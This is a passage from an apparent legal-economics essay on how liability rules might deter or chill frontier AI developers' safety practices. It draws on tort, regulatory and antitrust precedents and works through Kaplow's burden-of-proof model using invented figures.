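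Congress responded in February 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which lawmakers wrote was meant to overrule *Stratton Oakmont*. The section bars treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, and it protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the statute protected even a service that had been told about a defamatory post. Congress wanted to stop courts from punishing services for moderating, but the statute also removed most of their liability for failing to moderate.

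*Stratton Oakmont* shows that a legal rule can leave the more careful company worse off. The case offers little evidence of how companies respond to such a rule, because Congress replaced the rule within nine months. Prodigy also had a commercial reason to moderate, as online services still do when users and advertisers object to what they host.

A duty to warn that applied only to AI developers who scan their users' conversations would repeat the judge's mistake. The parallel is weaker for what a model itself writes, because Section 230 covers other people's content and probably not a chatbot's own words.

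### Audits and near misses

Under a policy announced in 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Several states went further and made internal audits privileged or promised immunity. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

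Protection helped, but so did the threat of being caught. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said one reason was to find violations before inspectors did. Neither source is conclusive, because companies like to give respectable reasons in surveys and regulators may inspect the facilities that have most to disclose. AI developers also face fewer inspectors. And environmental audits mostly check compliance with known rules, while a test of a new model may look for a danger that no rule covers.

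Aviation has the most admired reporting scheme. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood their approach clearance. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a safety reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has received the reports and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The programme has collected more than two million reports.

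Nobody knows how many of those reports pilots would have made without the promise, and flying became safer for many other reasons, including better aircraft and training. Still, the failed first attempt suggests that it matters who receives the reports. The scheme protects individuals from their regulator but leaves airlines open to tort suits, so it is weak evidence for giving companies immunity. A report of an AI developer's near miss could help its rivals as much as a report of United's would have helped TWA, but AI developers would have to describe the systems they compete on.

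### When lawsuits improved safety

Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that companies and regulators have missed, because lawyers can question witnesses under oath, obtain documents and pay engineers to examine parts. As Ramakrishnan notes, *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) found evidence that investigations by injured people's lawyers help to start US car recalls. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for access to the courts, adds that recalls following litigation were on average four times larger than others, and that the vast majority involved more dangerous defects. The recalls examined included those for General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags.

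The fourfold difference does not show that the lawsuits caused the recalls, because a dangerous defect in a popular car injures more people and so would produce both more lawsuits and a larger recall. Lawyers may also keep what they learn to themselves. Injured people filed 66 tyre-failure suits against Ford and Firestone from 1993 onwards. Several of their lawyers recognised a pattern by 1996 but did not contact federal regulators, who opened a formal investigation only in May 2000.

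Carmakers have mixed incentives once they find a defect. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) warned them that lawyers increasingly build class actions on manufacturers' own recall documents, and that even a voluntary recall can invite a suit. But *The Intersection Between Product Compliance and Product Liability*, from the defence lawyers' association IADC, observed that a prompt, well-managed recall can help defeat a class action. Both sources offer lawyers' advice, without data on how often carmakers delay recalls for fear of lawsuits. An AI developer can withdraw a model from its own servers far more cheaply than a carmaker can replace a million airbags, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

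Hospitals offer a better comparison because some states have capped malpractice damages and others have not. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable injuries to hospital patients rose relative to states without new caps. This is direct evidence that liability had been improving care. However, *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care.

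American anaesthetists made unusually good use of lawsuits to improve safety. In the mid-1980s their professional society began studying insurers' files on closed malpractice claims to learn how patients had been hurt. Many of the injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught, and the society adopted monitoring standards in 1986. Deaths from anaesthesia fell sharply, though new drugs and equipment also contributed. The research was possible because patients had sued and insurers agreed to share their files.

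Liability appears to have had a modest effect on safety in manufacturing. Wagner cites a 1988 survey of 250 companies in which 19% had improved product safety in anticipation of liability and 13% had redesigned products. She notes that these figures may be low because liability has little influence or because companies have found reliable ways to escape it.

### Effects on medicine and new products

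Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits by ordering more tests and by restricting their practice. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in six specialties in Pennsylvania. About 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Of those who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had ordered a scan that the patient did not need. And 42% of the doctors had restricted their practice over the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* (Kaplow) cites the survey as evidence that fear of mistaken liability discourages useful conduct.

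Doctors gave these accounts themselves during a malpractice insurance crisis, when many of them wanted the law changed. Insurance costs alone might have driven some out of risky work. Even so, the extra scans complicate Wagner's argument. A doctor who misses a tumour is likely to be sued for not ordering the scan, while a scan that finds one is not evidence against the doctor. Chemical makers were in the opposite position. An AI developer could be in either position, depending on whether courts treat a missing test or a bad result as more serious.

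Limiting liability does not reliably help innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) compared medical-device patents across US states as some limited doctors' liability. Patenting fell after the reforms, especially in fields where doctors had been most likely to face a claim. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer. By the same logic, businesses liable for what AI agents do might pay for better monitoring tools. But patents are a rough measure of innovation, and the study found no effect on the most valuable ones.

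The same economists found a strong chilling effect when liability reached suppliers. Around 1990 the maker of a failed jaw implant went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in it. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants added to the alarm. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, because the market was tiny for them and the potential damages were enormous. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patenting fell by about a third relative to the other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting in these materials did not change significantly.

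The comparison makes a general slump in medical technology an unlikely explanation, though bad publicity about implants may also have reduced demand. When a frontier developer sells to a small, risky group of customers, it is in a similar position to DuPont. Security researchers, for example, might bring in little revenue and need the same abilities that could help someone write a worm. A developer worried about liability could refuse to serve them, but it would find it much harder to give up general-purpose models, which are its main business.

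Liability can drive manufacturers out of a market, as it did with the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), families filed only nine suits over the vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three US manufacturers stopped selling it, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Later research largely cleared the vaccine of causing the permanent brain damage alleged in many claims, so holding manufacturers liable would often have been a mistake.

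In 1986, Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme, funded by a tax on each vaccine dose, and restricted suits against manufacturers. Supply stabilised and companies developed new vaccines. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein 2004) found that clinical trials of new vaccines rose about 2.5-fold for diseases affected by policies that made vaccines more profitable. The compensation scheme was only one of three such policies, and the other two increased demand, so the rise does not measure the effect of liability alone.

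Vaccines offer the strongest argument of all the cases for limiting liability, but frontier AI lacks most of the features that made those limits reasonable. Regulators must approve a vaccine before it can be sold, and public agencies monitor side effects afterwards. Vaccination also protects people who never pay for it, and a compensation scheme covers people injured by vaccines. Congress removed much of the threat of lawsuits against vaccine makers, but they already had to test their products. A similar limit for AI developers would remove one of the few outside pressures on them to test.

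## How to weigh deterrence against chilling

Anyone drafting a liability rule needs a way to compare the harmful conduct it deters with the useful conduct it discourages. Frank Easterbrook made this comparison informally for competition law in 1984. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow turned it into a model of how strong the evidence should be before a court imposes liability.

### Kaplow's model

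Kaplow imagines that some people have a chance to do something harmful, while others have a chance to do something harmless that a court might mistake for it. Everyone would gain from acting, but by different amounts. An enforcement agency examines a fraction of these acts, and a court decides each examined case on imperfect evidence.

People know all this before they act, and they compare their gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of being examined, times the chance that the court then finds them liable, times the size of the penalty. If the expected penalty is larger, they don't act. Kaplow calls this deterrence when the act would have been harmful and chilling when it would have been harmless.

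If the court accepts weaker evidence, it will catch more people who did harm, but it will also penalise more people who did not. The best threshold is the point at which weakening the proof slightly would add as much in chilling costs as in deterrence benefits. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2012) gives the condition:

(h − b_H) · f_H(b_H) = γ · p_B′ · b_B · f_B(b_B)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
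| h | Harm to other people from one harmful act |
| b_H | Private gain from a harmful act that is only just worth doing; it equals the expected penalty for harmful acts |
| f_H(b_H) | How densely the private gains from harmful acts cluster around b_H |
| γ | Number of chances to do the harmless act for each chance to do the harmful one |
| p_B′ | Rise in the chance of mistaken liability for each unit rise in the chance of correct liability |
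| b_B | Private gain from a harmless act that is only just worth doing; it equals the expected penalty for harmless acts |
| f_B(b_B) | How densely the private gains from harmless acts cluster around b_B |

The left side measures the benefit of deterring slightly more harm. Stopping one harmful act saves society h but deprives the person of b_H, and f_H(b_H) measures how many people are close enough to the margin to change their minds. The right side measures the loss from the extra chilling. Society loses all of b_B, because stopping a harmless act prevents no harm. The law should demand less proof when the left side is larger and more when it is smaller.

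The two density terms matter because a modest change in the burden of proof will deter very few companies if nearly all of them already comply, or if breaking the rule is so profitable that nearly all of them break it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that frontier developers have 20 chances to take a harmful shortcut, such as releasing a model without a serious test, and 80 chances to adopt a good practice, such as writing a frank report on a danger they have only partly fixed. A court may mistake such a report for proof of recklessness. The private gains from the shortcuts are spread evenly between zero and $50 million, and each shortcut does $200 million of harm to other people. The gains from the good practices are spread evenly between zero and $20 million. A regulator examines half of what developers do, and the penalty is $100 million.

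The legislature then makes developers prove that they took care. This burden shift raises the chance of liability in both kinds of case.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of liability for an examined shortcut | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected penalty for a shortcut | $15 million | $35 million |
| Shortcuts deterred, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Chance of liability for an examined good practice | 0.05 | 0.2 |
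| Expected penalty for a good practice | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Good practices chilled, out of 80 | 10 | 40 |

The first expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 × $100 million, or $15 million. The gains from the 20 shortcuts are spread evenly up to $50 million, so 15/50 of them, or six, are no longer worth taking.

The shift deters eight more shortcuts. Each would have earned its developer $15 million to $35 million, with an average of $25 million, so stopping one is worth $175 million to society on average, and stopping all eight is worth $1.4 billion. The shift also chills 30 more good practices, worth $6.25 million each on average, for a loss of about $188 million. The net gain to society is about $1.2 billion.

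The loss is small partly because developers first give up the practices that benefit them least. But as the chance of mistaken liability rises fourfold, the total cost of chilling rises sixteenfold, from $12.5 million to $200 million, because developers give up more practices and more valuable ones. Even so, all 80 practices together are worth only $800 million to the developers, so on these figures the shift would be worthwhile even if developers gave up all of them.

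Kaplow's condition suggests that the legislature could go further. After the shift, the left side is (200 − 35) × 0.02 = 3.3, in millions of dollars, and the right side is 4 × p_B′ × 10 × 0.05 = 2p_B′. The two sides are equal when p_B′ is 1.65, that is, when each further percentage point of correct liability brings 1.65 points of mistaken liability. Over the whole shift, each point of correct liability brought less than 0.4 points of mistaken liability.

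The example treats shortcuts and good practices as separate opportunities, but sometimes they are alternatives. A developer that will release its model regardless, for instance, must either test it first or skip the test. Kaplow shows that the effect of liability on such a choice depends only on the difference between the two options' chances of liability. The burden shift raises that difference from 0.25 to 0.5, so skipping the test is worthwhile only if it saves more than $25 million, up from $12.5 million. Here the shift encourages testing, even though it also makes courts more likely to penalise developers that test. Chilling is a danger mainly for practices that a developer can drop without taking a shortcut, such as sharing its findings with rivals.

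### Why "more likely than not" is right only by chance

Courts applying the usual civil standard consider how likely it is that this defendant did wrong. Kaplow's condition depends instead on how a change in the standard would alter what people do, and it can lead to a very different result.

Before the shift, developers take 14 shortcuts and adopt 70 good practices. The regulator examines half of each, and the courts impose liability in about 2.1 shortcut cases and 1.75 good-practice cases on average, so about 55% of the developers that pay took a shortcut. After the shift, developers take 6 shortcuts and adopt 40 good practices. The courts impose liability in 2.1 shortcut cases and 4 good-practice cases, so about 34% of the developers that pay took a shortcut. A court that insisted on "more likely than not" could not apply the new rule, even though the rule makes society $1.2 billion better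 off.

Court records would make the shift look like a failure, because they would show the same number of careless developers paying as before and more than twice as many careful ones. The benefit comes entirely from eight shortcuts that developers were deterred from taking, which would not appear in those records.

The best threshold depends on the harm done, the private gains and the number of people at the margin, none of which enters directly into the more-likely-than-not test. Kaplow writes that it would be "a pure coincidence" if the test produced the best threshold. The best rule may accept weak evidence when the harm is enormous and there is little useful conduct to chill, and may come close to immunity when the harm is slight and many useful acts look like the harmful one.

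Counting wrongful verdicts is also a poor way to measure chilling, because the count can fall as chilling gets worse. In the example, the number of careful developers held liable peaks at four, when the chance of mistaken liability is 0.2. Above that rate, the number falls because so few developers still adopt the practice.

Many people would think it unfair to make careful developers pay in order to deter others. Kaplow's basic model leaves out this objection because it counts only the benefits and harms of what people do. He shows how to count each mistaken penalty as a separate social harm, but doing so could raise or lower the best threshold of proof. Requiring stronger proof protects the people who come to court, but it also discourages fewer people from acting, so more of them end up there.

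### More inspection or higher penalties

A government can also deter shortcuts by inspecting more conduct or raising the penalty. Both chill fewer good practices for each shortcut deterred than lowering the standard of proof does. A lower standard adds liability only in cases where the evidence was previously too weak, and a high proportion of those added findings are mistaken. More inspection brings in cases with strong evidence as well as weak, and a higher penalty applies to cases the developer would have lost anyway.

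| Change from the starting point | Extra shortcuts deterred | Extra good practices chilled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the burden of proof | 8 | 30 | About $1,210 million |
| Examine everything instead of half | 6 | 10 | About $1,030 million, minus the cost of the inspections |
| Raise the penalty from $100 million to $233 million | 8 | 13 | About $1,340 million |

A lower standard of proof and more inspection are therefore substitutes. A lower standard requires no extra inspectors, but it discourages useful conduct more than inspection does. Inspection may be expensive for AI because it takes people who can judge a frontier developer's tests. Developers' duties in California and New York are mainly to publish and report. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or credibly neutral experts urgently need the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks properly.

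Higher penalties look best in the table, and in Kaplow's basic model the ideal penalty is the highest possible, combined with a demanding standard of proof. He acknowledges that real legal systems rarely work this way. In practice, a company may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what it owes, and raising a penalty beyond its means adds no deterrence. A cautious company may also fear a small chance of ruin far out of proportion to the expected penalty.

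### When good practices help other people

In Kaplow's basic model, a harmless act benefits only the person who does it, but safety practices often have external benefits, meaning they help people other than the developer who pays for them. For example, a test may reveal a weakness that rival models share, and an incident report may help a hospital block the next attack.

Kaplow notes that such a benefit would be easy to add. If each good practice is worth an extra e to other people, b_B + e replaces b_B on the right side of the condition. A developer that considers only its own profits will ignore e, so it will drop the same practices as before, but society will lose more from each one.

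In the example, chilling 30 good practices now costs $188 million plus 30 times e. The burden shift is no longer worthwhile when e exceeds about $40 million per practice. Ignoring the cost of inspection, more inspection or a higher penalty would still be worthwhile until e reached about $100 million, because those changes chill fewer practices.

Developers' safety practices probably have some benefit for outsiders. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The company may spend too little on safety because it does not capture all the value that its spending creates. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more broadly that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens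 companies' incentive to prevent them. But it also finds limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term, so some practices may benefit outsiders very little.

Rare disasters determine whether the benefit is likely to reach $40 million. On the figures given earlier, the hospital test and the resulting fixes are worth only $2 million to outsiders, while a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $100 billion disaster is worth $100 million. But a higher estimate of possible disasters also raises the estimated harm from shortcuts, and every extra $100 million of harm per shortcut raises the break-even point by about $27 million. With the other invented figures unchanged, the shift therefore does more good than harm as long as a good practice's benefit to outsiders is less than roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harm a shortcut does them.

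This calculation should include only practices that developers would otherwise adopt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. If a developer would already forgo a delay because of competition, liability cannot chill it, however much the delay would have benefited everyone else.

### When cases start only after harm

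The discussion so far has assumed a regulator that examines developers' conduct whether or not anything went wrong. A tort suit like the hospitals' starts only after someone has suffered harm. In Kaplow's version for such cases, investigators see the harm and then look for whoever caused it, and they sometimes pick the wrong person. Deterring harmful acts here also protects careful people, because fewer harmful acts lead to fewer investigations that could wrongly blame them.

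The expected penalty for a good practice is therefore multiplied by the share of shortcuts that developers still take. If the other figures stay the same, including the 0.5 chance of being examined, the expected penalty before the shift, when developers take 70% of the shortcuts, is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $1.75 million. After the shift, when they take 30%, it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $3 million. The shift chills five more good practices instead of 30, and it is worthwhile as long as the external benefit is below about $278 million per practice.

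In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow limits this result to cases where the doubt is over who caused the harm. Often everyone knows who caused it and the doubt is over whether that person behaved properly. In those cases, a careful person who causes harm can end up in court too. The hospitals' suit could involve both kinds of doubt. Until the hospitals know which model the attacker used, they might mistakenly sue a developer with no connection to the attack. Once the model has been identified from logs, the dispute is over the developer's care. A developer that fixed most of the problem and candidly recorded the rest would then be in much the same position as in the original example.

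Penalizing shortcuts only after they cause harm can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that one shortcut in ten causes $2 billion of harm and the other nine cause none. The average harm is still $200 million, but the penalty would have to rise from $100 million to $1 billion to deter as many shortcuts, because nine out of ten would never lead to a case. Some developers could not pay that much.

### What nobody knows about AI

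Kaplow concedes that the inputs to his formula vary with context and are hard to determine. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof* (2013), consider this fatal to the formula and call the informational costs "essentially, infinite". Kaplow had argued that applying the more-likely-than-not standard properly takes almost as much information, since a court would need to know how many harmful and harmless acts come before it. Allen and Stein reply that juries instead compare the two sides' stories and choose the more plausible one, without calculating probabilities.

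Allen and Stein's objection is strong against asking judges to work out a new threshold for each type of dispute, but weaker against using the model to draft a single rule for a handful of companies, because a legislature that leaves the burden where it is has also guessed at these quantities. They add that the law already weighs harm against benefit when it defines wrongdoing. The Learned Hand formula for negligence, for example, helps decide what counts as a shortcut, but it does not settle how sure a court should be that a developer took one.

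No one appears to have published measurements of how often courts would wrongly hold careful frontier AI developers liable, how much shifting the burden of proof would change that, or how many developers are close to taking a shortcut or dropping a good practice. The external benefit of a typical safety practice seems unmeasured too. The example also assumes developers' record-keeping stays the same, but a developer that must prove its care has more reason to keep records, which could make mistaken liability less likely.

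Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, provide a little evidence on how juries might behave. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI, including a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, among the victim, the AI system's user, the company that deployed it and the system itself. About 36% of participants put some blame on the system, and then had to reassign it because an AI system cannot be legally at fault. Participants moved some of this blame to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers counted. This suggests that juries may sometimes assign too little fault to a company, but the study did not test how often they would penalise a careful one.

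A similar experiment could estimate both error rates. Researchers could give mock jurors pairs of cases that differed only in whether the developer had taken care, and tell half the jurors that the developer had to prove it had taken care. The external benefit would be much harder to estimate, since much of it comes from preventing disasters, which can't be observed if they never happen.

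## The chilling-effect argument in competition law

Competition law has also lacked such measurements. For forty years, many of its judges and scholars have relied on a general argument that condemning harmless conduct (a false positive) is worse than allowing harmful conduct (a false negative), because false positives have a chilling effect on useful conduct.

US competition law, also called antitrust, rests mainly on two sections of the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as a cartel's agreement to fix prices. Section 2 forbids monopolisation, which means gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. Both sections are so brief that judges have had to write most of the rules. A company that loses to a private plaintiff generally pays three times the damage it caused.

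### Easterbrook's premises

Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, gave the argument its best-known form. He was then a law professor in Chicago and became a federal appeals judge the following year. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Courts cannot reliably tell harmful conduct from beneficial conduct. Companies keep trying new contracts and ways of selling, and it can take economists years to work out what a new practice is for.
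2. Wrongly condemning a beneficial practice does damage far beyond the case. The precedent binds other companies, and cautious lawyers steer their clients away from anything similar.
3. Wrongly excusing a harmful practice does less lasting damage. If a company uses the practice to raise its prices, the high prices attract new competitors, who bring them down again.
4. The rules should therefore err towards acquittal.

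Priest (2010), in *The Limits Of Antitrust And The Chicago School Tradition*, traces some of the ideas behind this argument to Aaron Director and Ronald Coase, two Chicago scholars who expected judges to make mistakes and thought markets dealt with monopoly better than governments did. Under the method now called error-cost analysis, the best rule is the one with the lowest total cost from false positives, false negatives and litigation. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, finds this method in work from the 1970s.

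Easterbrook still saw a role for antitrust law, conceding that the long run "may be a long time coming" and that the law could hurry it along. But he wanted plaintiffs to get past several filters before a court examined a practice closely. They would have to show, for example, that the defendant had market power (the ability to hold prices above the competitive level) and that the practice could enrich the defendant by harming consumers. He also wanted courts to treat suits by business rivals with great suspicion, because vigorous competition hurts rivals as well as unfair competition.

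Critics often reply that the US government brings very few monopolisation cases, so there can't be many false positives. Wright (2009), in *More on Error Costs*, answers that a false positive does harm beyond the one practice a court condemns. He is right that counting verdicts is a poor test, for the reasons Kaplow's model gives. But this also makes the chilling-effect argument hard to check, because there is no record of the practices that firms were afraid to try.

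### Why price cuts are the standard example

In predatory pricing, a company sells at a loss to drive out its rivals, then raises its prices. The initial price cut looks just like ordinary competition. Suppose a manufacturer lowers the price of a television from $400 to $350. Buyers save $50 a set whatever the manufacturer intends. Any harm comes later, and only if the rivals leave, the price goes up and no new competitor appears.

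A company that fears a lawsuit can easily stay safe by continuing to charge $400. A false positive therefore leads to the high prices that competition law exists to prevent. The argument fits few other kinds of conduct so well.

In *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Zenith and another American company accused a group of Japanese manufacturers of conspiring for two decades to sell televisions in the United States at a loss. The Court thought the alleged plan made little economic sense. The conspirators would have had to share years of certain losses, and each would have been tempted to cheat. They would have profited only if they later won a monopoly, kept newcomers out and escaped prosecution for price fixing.

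The Japanese companies' share of the market had risen from a fifth or less to nearly half, but RCA and Zenith still had the two largest shares. The Court quoted Easterbrook's estimate that the cartel would have to last at least thirty years, longer than any in history.

The Court therefore raised the plaintiffs' burden of production. If a theory is economically implausible, the plaintiff needs more persuasive evidence than usual to reach a jury, and evidence that fits lawful competition just as well as conspiracy is not enough. The Court wrote that mistaken inferences in such cases are especially harmful because "they chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect".

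People who quote that line tend to leave out the passage that follows, where the Court said that judges must usually balance the fear of chilling against the need to catch conspiracies, and that the balance in this case was unusually one-sided. A failed predatory scheme is expensive for the companies that try it, so they have a reason to avoid it even if no court would punish them. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, there is therefore little reason to worry that ending weak suits early would encourage such conspiracies.

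The Court's scepticism about this market proved justified. The monopoly prices never came, and in 1995 LG took control of Zenith. LG is from Korea, one of the countries whose manufacturers Easterbrook had expected to keep prices down. The Court's broader claim, that predatory pricing is rare and hardly ever works, is less certain. Baker cites studies that found successful predation in industries from sugar refining to shipping and airlines, during periods when the law did little to stop it.

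### Copperweld and Trinko

The Supreme Court reasoned similarly to Easterbrook in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), though it did not rely on his article, which came out the same year. Copperweld, a steel company, had bought Regal Tube. When a former Regal manager set up a competitor, Copperweld sent a warning letter to the competitor's equipment supplier, which then backed out of the order. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired.

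The Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire, because they are really one business. A single company's conduct is unlawful under the Sherman Act only if it threatens monopoly, and the Court thought that a stricter rule might "dampen the competitive zeal of a single aggressive entrepreneur". It admitted that this left a gap, since one powerful company can restrain trade as much as two acting together. It accepted some false negatives so that judges would not have to review every aggressive business decision.

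The US Supreme Court extended the argument furthest beyond price cuts in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 statute required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to let rivals use its network. In late 1999 the rivals complained that many of their orders were going unfilled. After regulators investigated, Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. A law firm that was a telephone customer of AT&T, one of the rivals, then sued Verizon for monopolisation.

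The Court rejected the claim. Regulators were already policing Verizon's conduct, so an antitrust suit would add little. The Court weighed that small benefit against the risk of false positives. Slow service might have an innocent cause, and disputes over it would be highly technical and extremely numerous. The Court also doubted that judges could supervise the day-to-day sharing of a telephone network, even if they made no mistakes about liability.

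The opinion repeated the line from *Matsushita* about chilling, which fits this case less well. A price cut is valuable in itself, whereas nobody wants a telephone company to be slow with its rivals' orders. The Court worried that companies might invest less if they had to share what they build. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about a side effect and needs evidence, while the value of low prices does not. The reasoning also depends heavily on the regulators. The Court said that where no regulation performs the function of antitrust, the benefits of antitrust are worth its sometimes considerable disadvantages.

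### Baker's attack on the premises

Baker, a law professor and former chief economist of the Federal Trade Commission, accepts error-cost analysis as a method and agrees that the strict antitrust rules of the 1960s and early 1970s probably chilled useful conduct. But he objects that conservatives repeatedly apply the method with false assumptions, most of which exaggerate the harm from false positives or understate the harm from false negatives.

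The most important of these assumptions is that new competitors will correct a court's mistake. Its defenders point to General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox, which all eventually lost their dominance. Baker replies that they generally kept it for decades. Dominant companies can also keep newcomers out, as the *Lorain Journal*, an Ohio newspaper, tried to do by keeping advertisers away from a new radio station.

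Cartels also last longer than Easterbrook suggested when he wrote that they rarely survive five years. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which lasted more than eight years on average. About 28% lasted at least a decade. Antitrust enforcement ended 80% of the cartels in the study, so many would otherwise have lasted longer. The sample may leave out cartels that collapsed before anyone could catch them, though Baker cites other work that generally supports drawing conclusions from detected cartels.

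Baker also denies that bad precedents last longer than bad companies. The Supreme Court took ten years to overrule *Schwinn*, a 1967 decision that was too hard on manufacturers who restricted where their dealers could sell, but lower courts had found ways to avoid applying it before then. A possible counterexample is the 1911 ban on resale price maintenance, in which a manufacturer sets the minimum price that shops may charge. The ban lasted until 2007. Baker answers that the Court had begun narrowing it within a decade, and that scholars still disagree about whether it was a mistake. These few cases can't establish which kind of error usually lasts longer, but they make it hard to assume that wrongful condemnations do.

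The best answer to Easterbrook is that wrongful acquittals create precedents too. For about a decade, US appeals courts mostly allowed makers of brand-name drugs to settle patent disputes by paying makers of cheap generic versions to stay off the market. The Supreme Court opened these deals to challenge only in 2013. The Federal Trade Commission had estimated that the deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. New competitors could not correct the courts' mistake, because the deals existed to keep them out.

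Easterbrook also argued that if most instances of a practice are harmless, the rules should favour defendants. Baker objects that enforcers do not pick their targets at random, so the cases that reach court may be much more harmful than average. He adds that if a practice rarely does harm in a country that bans its harmful uses, the ban may be the reason.

Baker's best evidence for that second point is a study by Alexander MacKay and David Smith. After the Supreme Court lifted the federal ban on resale price maintenance in 2007, some states kept their own bans. MacKay and Smith followed more than 1,000 categories of branded goods and compared the 15 states most likely to permit the practice with the nine most likely to forbid it. When prices changed in the permissive states, they were usually higher, and sales were usually lower. If manufacturers had been using minimum prices to pay for better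 service, sales should have risen. But the study did not systematically check which manufacturers had set minimum prices, and other scholars have questioned how much it proves.

Baker is less convincing when he accuses conservatives of doubting courts selectively. He argues that if judges cannot tell good exclusion of rivals from bad, they should have as much trouble with price-fixing, which is also occasionally useful. But so few price-fixing agreements are useful that a strict rule against them would chill little useful conduct even if courts applied it clumsily, and Kaplow's formula gives the same result.

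### Williamson's alternative

If neither kind of error is always worse, a court could try to weigh the harm and the benefit in each case. In 1968, the economist Oliver Williamson showed how to do this for mergers. A merger may raise prices because it removes a competitor, and it may cut costs because the two companies combine their operations. Williamson proposed estimating both effects and comparing them.

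Suppose an industry sells 100 units at $100 each, which is also what they cost to make. After a merger, the price rises to $110 and sales fall to 90. The remaining buyers pay $900 more in total, but the merged company receives that money, so Williamson did not count it as a loss to society. He counted only the loss from the ten units that people no longer buy. On average, these were worth $5 more to buyers than they cost to make, so the total loss is $50. If the merger cuts the cost of making each of the remaining 90 units by more than 56 cents, society gains overall.

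The result changes considerably if the companies already had market power. Carlton (2023) examines how such existing distortions alter the cost of antitrust errors, and notes that Williamson knew his analysis would need adjusting for them. If the units cost $80 to make and already sold for $100, each lost sale destroys $25 of value on average instead of $5. The merger must then save about $2.78 per unit to break even, five times as much as before. Wrongly allowing a harmful merger is therefore more costly in an already uncompetitive market, and so is wrongly blocking one that would have lowered prices, because each extra sale would have been worth more.

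Easterbrook's doubts about courts apply fully to this method. Whether a merger is good or bad may depend on a cost saving of half a percent, which is smaller than the likely error in any forecast, and the merging companies hold most of the figures. In his later work on contracts, Williamson relied more on presumptions. He thought courts should presume that an unusual contract saves costs, but look more closely when a market has few competitors and is hard to enter.

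### The four steps in United States v. Microsoft

In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC set out a procedure that avoids both open-ended balancing and a burden that stays on one side throughout. Once the plaintiff has shown that the defendant has monopoly power, the case goes through four steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the conduct harmed competition and, through it, consumers. Harm to a rival is not enough.
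2. The company may offer a justification, for example that the conduct made its product better. The justification must be genuine, and the company has to support it.
3. The plaintiff may rebut the justification.
4. If the justification survives, the plaintiff must prove that the harm outweighs the benefit.

Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. It feared Netscape's browser, Navigator, because programmers might start writing software for the browser instead of for Windows. The government challenged many of the steps Microsoft took to promote its own browser, Internet Explorer, and the court found some of them unlawful but not others. It judged them by their effects and used evidence of intent only to help it understand those effects. Australia has since written an effects test into its competition statute.

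| Microsoft's conduct | Its justification | Result |
|---|---|---|
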